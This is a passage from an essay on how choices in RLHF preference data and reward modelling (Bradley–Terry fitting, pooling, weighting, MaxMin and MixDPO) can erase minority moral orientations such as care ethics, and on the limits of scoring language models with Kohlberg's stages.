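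PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, is much more open. It contains about 27,000 comparisons by 1,500 annotators and records each annotator's background and individual choices, so researchers can check whether different groups prefer different responses. The annotators wrote their own requests, with an emphasis on subjects where people's values differ, and chose between responses from 21 models. The dataset includes American and British subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but only about 1 per cent of its comparisons are in a language other than English. Of the datasets openly available at the time, it was probably the best designed to reveal disagreements about values.

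### The responses they choose between

Zhang and colleagues found that the responses annotators compare can leave out the kind of answer some of them want, and a better choice of annotators cannot solve this problem. Some people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every response shown is secular, the choices of religious and non-religious annotators may show which tone or length they prefer, but not whether they wanted a religious answer.

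To find out how often this happens, the researchers compared people's preferences with what models write. YouGov surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose between four responses to each. Three responses expressed different values, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

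Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, with secular-rational ones. The second contrasts an emphasis on economic and physical security, called survival values, with an emphasis on individual freedom and tolerance, called self-expression values. For each dimension, the researchers offered one response at each end and a balanced one in between.

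People differed widely within every country, but the five countries looked much alike, perhaps because the requests were about everyday matters rather than politics or religion. A developer who surveyed only Americans would therefore have found most of the variety in this study. A developer who recruited an equal number of annotators from every country could still miss it by choosing similar people in each.

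The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. When the models answered in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The range of values they expressed covered only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41 per cent figure is less certain than the general finding because it excludes every choice of the default Llama answer. Americans chose that answer 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent, with the other countries in between. Many people evidently liked a typical model's answer, at least when the alternatives were three answers written to express particular views. The default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave people two answers of that kind to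 choose from. When the researchers counted those choices, preferences moved towards self-expression, but many people in every country still preferred survival values, and preferences between traditional and secular-rational values remained balanced.

Leaving out the default answers also makes each person's score depend on very few choices. About 14 of the 20 requests a person saw concerned the two dimensions. An American who chose the default 61 per cent of the time would have five or six choices left, or about three for each dimension. Scores based on three choices would vary a good deal even if everyone had the same tastes. The models' scores average over many more requests, so they would cluster more closely for that reason alone. However, almost all the models leaned the same way, which is hard to explain by chance.

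### Generating more varied responses

Developers usually obtain the responses for a comparison by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four such responses included one expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values.

The formula used earlier for Kohlberg's boys helps explain why. If each response has a probability *q* of expressing traditional values, the chance that at least one of four does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^4. For this to equal 15 per cent, *q* must be about 4 per cent. If *q* is the same for every request, annotators would need to see about 23 responses to have a 60 per cent chance of finding a traditional one.

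Zhang and colleagues instead told one model to write four responses together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once one response in the set expresses a value, the others become less likely to repeat it. They did not mention traditional or survival values in the instruction, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival response from 30 to 53 per cent.

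They then tested whether more varied responses helped models learn people's values. They paired the requests from PRISM with responses obtained in three ways. For each of the four values, an AI judge stood in for an annotator who held that value and picked the response that best expressed it. The researchers trained models on these choices and had the judge compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. A score of 50 per cent means training made no difference. The table shows the results for the larger of two Llama models, trained with one common method.

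| Value the judge favoured | One model, asked repeatedly | 21 models (PRISM's own responses) | One model, asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using 21 models helped very little because they resembled one another. Asking a single model for variety worked much better. The researchers repeated the test with four training methods and two sizes of model. The varied responses gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations, though some gains were only a few percentage points.

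This is strong evidence that the choice of responses limits what a model can learn, but weaker evidence about how well the method would work with people, because the judge always favoured one value and a real annotator may care more about accuracy or tone. The judge also recognised the values imperfectly, matching the researchers' own labels 86 per cent of the time on the traditional dimension and 78 per cent on the survival dimension.

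The team used its method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how often people disagree. Annotators also explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons. Most preference data include only people's verdicts, without the reasons that Kohlberg scored.

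### Whose values the trained models express

Researchers can also start from a finished model and ask whose views its answers resemble. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 answers from versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini with World Values Survey results from ten countries. The answers addressed ten personal dilemmas and were, on average, more individualist than the survey results. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points on the study's scale, compared with an average of 0.76. For Japan, the answers were 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey results, which the study attributes to outdated stereotypes.

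These results seem to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the five countries had similar preferences, but the two studies measured different things. A Nigerian who puts family first in a survey does not necessarily want a chatbot to give family-centred advice. Zhang and colleagues asked people which answer they wanted, which is better evidence of what would serve them. But personal dilemmas may reveal differences between countries that requests for travel tips do not.

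Survey comparisons have other weaknesses. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reviews evidence that small changes in wording can alter models' answers, and points out that researchers usually treat each survey question separately. If half of a population supports two policies and the other half opposes both, a model that chooses at random whether to support each policy would match the population on each question. But it would often support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the population does.

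In OpinionQA, an influential earlier study from 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of American survey respondents. Chalkidis reports that models trained on human feedback resembled liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, while models trained only on internet text were closer to moderates with lower incomes. Two other 2023 studies, GlobalOpinionQA and "Which Humans?", extended such comparisons beyond the United States.

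The contrast in OpinionQA suggests that something in the later training changed whose opinions the models expressed, but it does not show that the models simply copied their annotators. More than half of the InstructGPT annotators lived in Southeast Asia, so if OpenAI's other annotators were similar, their nationality cannot explain why the models expressed opinions similar to those of prosperous American liberals. The annotators' education might explain it, as might the company's instructions or its preference for annotators who agreed with its researchers.

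### Are annotators' choices really preferences?

Collecting more diverse judgments will help only if those judgments reflect opinions people actually hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many do not. People often answer survey questions about which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The researchers think annotators do the same, especially when judging something as open to interpretation as harm or political neutrality.

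PRISM includes 683 cases in which one annotator scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of these cases. One annotator saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100, scores from which nobody could learn much about that person's values.

They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. One annotator gave a rating of 100 to a request for help in disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests.

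Verdicts can change easily when few people rate each request. If three of five annotators consider a request harmless and the researchers remove two of those three, a 3–2 majority for "harmless" becomes a 2–1 majority for "harmful". The 18.6 per cent figure applies to harm ratings by small groups, so it may not hold for choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better AI system.

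Consistency may be a poor test for moral judgments in particular. When a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, one annotator scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the annotator saw the answer once as balanced and once as evasive. Johnston's children, who could solve the porcupine's problem in terms of either justice or care, might have looked equally unreliable if she had asked them on two different days. A developer who removed such people for inconsistency would keep those who always see a problem the same way.

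Xu and colleagues take a more favourable view of disagreement. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed about more than 30 per cent of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. This is compatible with Ghafouri and colleagues' findings, since annotators can have real differences and still give unstable answers. To separate real differences from instability, developers would have to show several people the same responses and ask each of them again later.

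### How far the comparison with Kohlberg goes

PRISM is much like a study that adds girls to Kohlberg's sample but keeps the Heinz dilemma. Its annotators were more varied than those in earlier datasets, but the responses they saw gave them little chance to show how their values differed. The Oregon students' answers varied far more with the dilemma than with the student's sex. Zhang and colleagues' results similarly suggest that developers should pay at least as much attention to which responses annotators see as to who the annotators are.

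Omissions are harder to find in AI preference data than in Kohlberg's interviews. His participants answered in their own words, so later researchers could reread the interviews and notice what the manual had missed, as Snarey did with the kibbutz members. A record of which of four responses an annotator chose doesn't show whether she would have preferred a fifth. Written explanations help only if annotators mention what was missing.

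Missing moral orientations are in one respect easier to correct in AI preference data than in Kohlberg's research. His team took decades to follow 58 boys, whereas a developer can ask a model for more varied responses by adding one sentence to its instructions. This works because the models have already learned about traditional and survival values from their training text, although they seldom express them by default.

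The comparison is weakest on maturity, because Kohlberg assigned stages to people, whereas a reward model scores responses. Nobody concludes from those scores that an annotator reasons badly. But if the reward model gives low scores to the kind of answer some users need, those users will still get worse advice.

It is also unclear whether preference data omit care in Gilligan's sense. The studies of annotators and models described above measured traditional values, individualism or perceived harm, and did not sort people's reasons into care and justice. In the nearest evidence, a 2024 study, Ike Obi and colleagues found that the values in preference datasets mostly concerned information and knowledge, and less often well-being, helping others or civic life. Developers may have neglected care, or people may mostly ask chatbots for information. Valuing well-being also differs from care in Gilligan's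 sense, because someone can value others' well-being and still frame a problem in terms of rights.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe how care might go unnoticed even in large datasets. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same question twice would not reveal the difference. This is a failure of measurement invariance. Developers who saw only the choices might conclude that the annotators disagreed about the responses, when they had understood "helpful" differently.

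A researcher could look for the care orientation more directly with a request like "Help me talk to my mom". Suppose the request comes from a young woman whose mother disapproves of her leaving the family's religion. One response might help her defend her right to her own beliefs, and another might help her explain them in a way that keeps her close to her mother. If annotators saw both and explained their choices, coders could apply Lyons's scheme to the explanations. Coders would need the explanations because an annotator might choose the second response out of concern for the relationship or because it was better written.

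## How combining judgments can hide a minority orientation

Suppose a developer recruits some annotators who reason in terms of care, shows them answers of both kinds and records every choice correctly. Their orientation can still disappear when the developer combines thousands of choices into one set of scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score, *r*, and that an annotator's chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

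P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Training uses the choices people made to find the scores that make those choices most likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, the standard model assumes that all annotators share the same preferences. It therefore treats differences between two annotators' choices as chance.

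In the earlier example, the young woman who wants help talking to her mother could get a rule-based answer that defends her right to her own beliefs, or a relationship-based answer that helps her stay close to her mother. Suppose 85 per cent of annotators always choose the rule-based answer and 15 per cent always choose the other. The fitted gap is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. A system trained only to maximise reward will give the rule-based answer every time. The minority's choices made the gap smaller, but any gap in favour of the rule-based answer would produce the same behaviour.

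In practice, developers also penalise the system for moving too far from the model they started with. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard solution, in which β sets the strength of the penalty:

share of answers after training ∝ share before training × exp(r/β)

If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the trained system gives the rule-based answer 85 per cent of the time, the same rate as the annotators. If β is 0.5, it does so 97 per cent of the time. At 0.1, a common setting for training directly on people's choices, the relationship-based answer would appear about once in 34 million responses under the formula, though training may stop well before that point.

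The starting model matters as well. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case called preference collapse, in which the trained system discards minority opinions altogether. Suppose β is 1 but the starting model gives the relationship-based answer only 1 per cent of the time. After training, the model gives that answer 0.2 per cent of the time, although 15 per cent of annotators prefer it. Even if 85 per cent preferred it, the trained model would give it only about 5 per cent of the time.

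Combining choices can also hide how strongly each group prefers its answer. Suppose the 85 per cent only slightly prefer the rule-based answer, with a gap of 0.5, and choose it 62 per cent of the time. The other 15 per cent have a gap of 6 in the opposite direction and almost never choose it. The rule-based answer still wins 53 per cent of all comparisons. But the average gap, weighted by group size, favours the relationship-based answer by 0.15 × 6 − 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.48.

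Shirali and colleagues show that training on pooled choices ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives, a rule called the Borda count, rather than by average reward. They consider average reward the natural goal when one system has to serve everybody. Average reward also has a weakness, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly a person prefers an answer from how consistently they choose it. Someone who mildly but reliably prefers one answer gets the same large reward gap as someone for whom the choice matters a great deal.

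The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators see. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two groups of equal size disagree about which of two responses is better. Increasing a third response's share of the responses shown from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the other two, and collecting more data does not fix this.

### Lasting disagreement or noise

In the example above, annotators split into two groups with fixed preferences. The totals would be the same if all annotators felt the same way and each chose the rule-based answer 85 per cent of the time, or if 70 per cent always chose it and the rest had no preference and picked at random. A developer might respond differently in each case, for example by writing two kinds of answer, ignoring the variation or asking users what they want.

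Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a developer cannot distinguish these possibilities from anonymous choices between two responses, however many the developer collects. The table applies their formulas to the example.

| | Everyone wavers | Two fixed groups | Some have no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the rule-based answer | 85% | 85% | 85% |
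| Two different annotators disagree | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| One annotator, asked twice, changes her answer | 25.5% | 0% | 15% |
| Annotators who say "no preference" if allowed to | 0% | 0% | 30% |

A developer who asks the same people twice can measure lasting disagreement as follows:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators)

This gives 0 if everyone wavers, 0.51 if there are two fixed groups, and 0.21 if some people have no preference. The last figure is above zero even though nobody in that population favours the relationship-based answer, so a researcher who relied only on repeated questions could infer a minority orientation that doesn't exist. Adding a "no preference" option removes the ambiguity.

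The proof assumes that an annotator's second answer depends only on her lasting preferences. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it to seem consistent, the formula overstates lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, where this cannot happen.

Developers need still more information to learn what each group wants. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers cannot identify hidden types of annotator from choices between pairs of responses and need rankings of three or more. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), repeated comparisons revealed three groups among 60 simulated raters, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. But the researchers had programmed each group to follow its own preference 80 to 85 per cent of the time. People may not divide so neatly by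 moral orientation, since most of Gilligan and Attanucci's participants used both justice and care.

### What weights can and cannot restore

If annotators with a care orientation are too rare in a sample, a developer can count their choices more heavily. Suppose 15 per cent of the population holds the orientation, but only 20 of 1,000 annotators do. Each of the 20 needs a weight of 0.15/0.02, or 7.5, and each of the other 980 a weight of 0.85/0.98, or about 0.87. Unequal weights make estimates less precise, as if the sample were smaller:

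effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (20 × 7.5² + 980 × 0.87²), or about 537 with unrounded weights. Weighting has reduced it by nearly half, and the developer still knows little about the minority. If 12 of the 20 prefer one relationship-based answer to another, the true share among people like them could easily be from about 40 to 80 per cent. Weighting cannot help at all if none of the 1,000 holds the orientation, because the sample then contains no minority judgments to weight.

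Even correct weights only restore the minority's share of the total to 15 per cent. If the developer then fits one set of scores, the relationship-based answer still loses by 85 to 15.

Developers also need to know who holds the orientation, but they usually know only demographics such as age and sex. Balancing a pool by these traits helps only to the extent that the traits predict how people reason. At the rates implied by the average sex difference in care reasoning, an all-male pool of 1,000 would include about 20 people with a care focus, and a sex-balanced pool of the same size would include about 29. If the developer had already screened out annotators who judged differently from its researchers, weighting the remaining women more heavily might just amplify the views of women who agreed with the researchers.

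### Training on a representative panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to make annotators more representative by using sortition, a method borrowed from citizens' assemblies that chooses people by lot. They drew a panel of 145 from PRISM's 1,394 usable annotators, with quotas that matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

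They trained one version of a Llama model on the panel's choices alone. They trained another on everyone's choices, weighting each person by their chance of being selected in the lottery. They compared these with versions trained on all of PRISM and on PRISM's own representative American subset. To evaluate the models, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and ranked the models' answers.

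| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted data against all of PRISM | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Panel against all of PRISM | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Panel against PRISM's American subset | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

The panel's advantage over the full dataset is substantial, but representativeness may not explain most of it. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has the same training objective as the average of all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the main cause, the weighted version should have done nearly as well as a typical panel, yet it barely beat the full dataset. The researchers drew only one panel for the main comparison, and it may have been lucky. They also trained every version for the same number of steps, so training went through the panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times and the full dataset's 57,750 only twice. When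 they shortened training for the smaller datasets, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps narrowed slightly.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, because the researchers needed people from elsewhere to fill the quotas. They acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. If 15 per cent of PRISM's annotators held a care orientation, as in the earlier example, a panel of 145 would include about 22 such people, and one set of scores could still hide their choices. The evaluation might not reveal this, because the minority's concerns may also have received too few votes to become principles.

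### Allowing for different strengths of preference

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) changed the formula instead of the annotators. Ordinary training treats everyone as equally sensitive to a given gap in scores. MixDPO multiplies the gap by a sensitivity that varies from one comparison to another, and learns how widely it varies. The researchers tried log-normal and gamma distributions for this sensitivity.

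They tested the method on three preference datasets. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether a trained model's answers were better than those the same model gave before preference training. The table shows the win rates for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment (English only) | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
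| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

The gains were larger on the two datasets designed to capture differing values. On PRISM, MixDPO also separated preferred from rejected responses more clearly for annotators in various demographic groups. But the gamma version did much worse on Anthropic's data, and a Llama model showed the same fall, from 71.6 to 54.9 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the MixDPO researchers' statement that the method improves results for subgroups without affecting overall performance.

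MixDPO cannot recover a minority orientation whose holders prefer a different answer, because the sensitivity is always positive. In the model, everyone agrees on which response is better and differs only in how reliably they choose it. In the 85–15 example, MixDPO would treat the 15 per cent, who always chose the relationship-based answer, as people who could hardly tell the two answers apart. Imai and colleagues list this as a limitation, explaining that they modelled variation in the strength of preferences but not in their direction.

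### Separate scores for separate groups

A developer who knows which annotators belong to which group can train a reward model for each. A 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF does this and then trains the system to make the lowest group reward as high as possible. Suppose each group gets a reward of 1 for its preferred answer and 0 for the other. If the system gives the rule-based answer with probability *p*, the majority gets *p* on average and the minority gets 1 − *p*. The lower of the two is highest when *p* is one half, so the system gives each answer half the time, even though 85 per cent of people prefer the rule-based one.

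This keeps the relationship-based answer but gives many people an answer they do not want. The system would serve the young woman better by asking what she wants from the conversation, or by helping her both defend her beliefs and stay close to her mother.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF works poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. Their alternative identifies traits that different groups' judgments have in common, so that a small group's reward model can also draw on other people's data. It improved win rates by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF. Sharing data probably helps most when a minority wants many of the same things as everyone else, such as clarity and accuracy, and may help less with whatever makes the minority's moral orientation distinctive.

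Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic problem with serving the worst-off group. People's choices reveal only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for one group would not change any predicted choice, but it could change which group appears worst off. A developer therefore has to decide how to compare scores between groups using something other than the choices.

Training separate reward models also requires sorting annotators into groups, and a care orientation does not follow demographic lines closely. Other methods are designed to infer the groups from the annotators' choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews several that alternate between assigning annotators to hidden types and training a system for each type until the results stabilize. These methods suit a moral orientation better in principle, but they need the richer feedback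 described earlier, such as rankings or several judgments from each person.

### Should a system preserve every disagreement?

A developer should not preserve every minority preference. For example, 15 per cent of annotators might prefer a response that tells users to clean a bathroom with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be better where widely accepted ideas of truth or safety matter more than individual tastes. Saravanan and colleagues likewise do not claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values worth respecting.

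The objection is right, but it does not support pooling the choices. The fitted gap is 1.73 for both the dangerous cleaning advice and the young woman's conversation with her mother, so a developer cannot tell from the score which minority to overrule. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) distinguishes disagreement between valid answers from error, and argues that the way developers combine judgments determines which interpretations a system can still learn from. Developers can record the disagreement, find out why people disagreed and then decide whether to act on it. They may well reject the minority's answer, but others will be able to examine that decision.

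Whoever judges which answers are valid may still not recognize care as a moral orientation. A developer who thinks all good advice rests on rights could dismiss relationship-based answers as evasive, much as a scorer might have dismissed Amy's suggestion that Heinz talk to the druggist. Asking annotators for their reasons gives some protection against this. Someone who wants the young woman to keep a good relationship with her mother can explain why that matters, while someone who prefers the bleach answer is unlikely to have a reason that holds up once they understand the chemistry.

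### What a Kohlberg score says about a language model

Developers and researchers might hope to detect a missing orientation by testing the finished system. Some have tested models using Kohlberg's stages. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma. They asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning and the answer a moral philosopher would give, and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models then assigned each response to a stage.

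| Stage | Models' responses | Assumed human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

In total, 86 per cent of the responses scored at stage 5 or 6. Each model also scored at about the same stage on every dilemma. Kasat and colleagues propose that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the underlying development. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

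The human figures are a weak basis for comparison. They are round numbers, and the paper attributes its human baseline partly to the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The experiment recorded their choices but not their reasons, so it could not have shown their stage of moral reasoning. The distribution of stages also depends on who is sampled and which scoring rules are used. In Baumrind's study, more than half of the parents scored at stage 5 or 6, under rules that still included stage 6.

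The scoring is uncertain too. Kasat and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 as judges, which gave average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. No human scorers checked these results. Similar averages do not show that the judges agreed about individual responses, and all three may tend to score talk of rights and dignity highly. The researchers acknowledge this risk and a possible circularity, since developers train models to write the sort of answer that Kohlberg placed at the top.

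The paper also reports inconsistent figures for how far the models differ from people. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, *p* and *q*, with their average, *m*:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 for the models, but another puts them all above 0.60, with a mean of 0.71, so at least one is wrong. The percentages in the table above give a divergence of 0.36, or 0.60 if one takes the square root, as some software does. This calculation does not show which caption is wrong, because the average divergence of separate models can be higher than the divergence of their pooled responses. The models' answers clearly scored higher than the assumed human ones, but the reported size of the difference is unreliable.

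The small variation between dilemmas is weaker evidence of rigid reasoning than it seems, because scores near the top of a six-point scale have little room to vary. The training explanation is also doubtful. Kasat and colleagues say a model tuned for coding scored lower than its general-purpose counterparts, but its average of 5.33 was higher than GPT-4o's 5.22.

Human scorers working with different dilemmas reached different results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, asked 14 models to play a teacher facing 88 dilemmas from school life. Nine experts voted on whether each answer was preconventional (scored 1), conventional (2) or postconventional (3). In English, five of the models averaged about 2, the conventional level. One of them, DeepSeek R1, averaged 1.97, although its mean stage in Kasat and colleagues' study was 5.33, well into the postconventional range.

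When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, DeepSeek R1 averaged 2.92, and the other four models rose by almost as much. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the cultural norms in the models' training data. Since most of the other models hardly changed, such a large jump in these five may also have come from the translation or the scoring. One other model has identical scores in both languages for every type of dilemma, which looks like a mistake in the table. At the least, the two studies make it unsafe to report a model's stage without naming the dilemmas, language and scorers used.

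The teacher study also repeats the problem Gilligan identified. In English, the 14 models averaged 2.41 on dilemmas that set a caring climate against formal rules, 2.39 on those about confidentiality, and 2.51 on those about fair distribution. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are weaker at emotional and relational problems. But Kohlberg's system places concern for others at stage 3, which belongs to the conventional level, so an expert following it might give a thoughtful answer about a pupil's needs a 2 because it was about care. The differences are small, and dilemmas about pupils' families scored highest, at 2.54, so neither explanation fits the whole pattern.

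On a Kohlberg scale, the loss of care could even look like progress. If a model gives rights-based answers (scored at stage 5) 70 per cent of the time and relationship-based answers (scored at stage 3) 30 per cent of the time, its average score is 4.4. If it gives only rights-based answers after training on pooled preferences, its average rises to 5, although it can no longer help the users who wanted relationship-based answers.

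### Tests that count care separately

Many tests of moral reasoning in AI still have no category for care. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) lists the five parts of ETHICS, a 2021 benchmark, as justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) sorts models' explanations of trolley dilemmas by whether they appeal to outcomes or to rules, which leaves no separate category for concern about someone's needs.

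Some recent researchers treat care as a separate category. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) classifies the reasoning that models produce in several languages and finds that care ethics is a steady secondary theme. In Hindi, duty was the leading framework, and care was also prominent. This suggests that models have not lost care reasoning altogether, although classifying a response's reasoning as care does not show whether its advice was good.

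*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) uses both Kohlberg's stages and the five moral foundations, in which care means sensitivity to suffering, kindness and protection. It warns that models placed at stages 5 and 6 may only be fluent in the language of rights and universal principles. The same caution applies to care, because a model that ranks it first may have learned that people approve of the word and may still lecture someone in difficulty about her rights.

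*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) puts care in the instructions instead of the scoring. Researchers told 12 models to reason from a standard list of human values together with care ethics, then checked their verdicts against the accepted answers in four datasets. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests whether researchers can edit a model so that its interpretation of an action fits care ethics or departs from it. One such action is making a list of special dates, which a model would normally describe as thoughtful. Both studies show that researchers can describe care to a model in enough detail to influence its answers, but neither measures how mature the model's care reasoning is.

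Human coders could help fill that gap by using Skoe's Ethic of Care Interview to score a model's advice, for instance about a parent who needs looking after. Researchers could then change the facts, as in the case of the proctor who drank. If the parent refuses help or the carer falls ill, advice based on care should change, while advice that only uses caring language might not.
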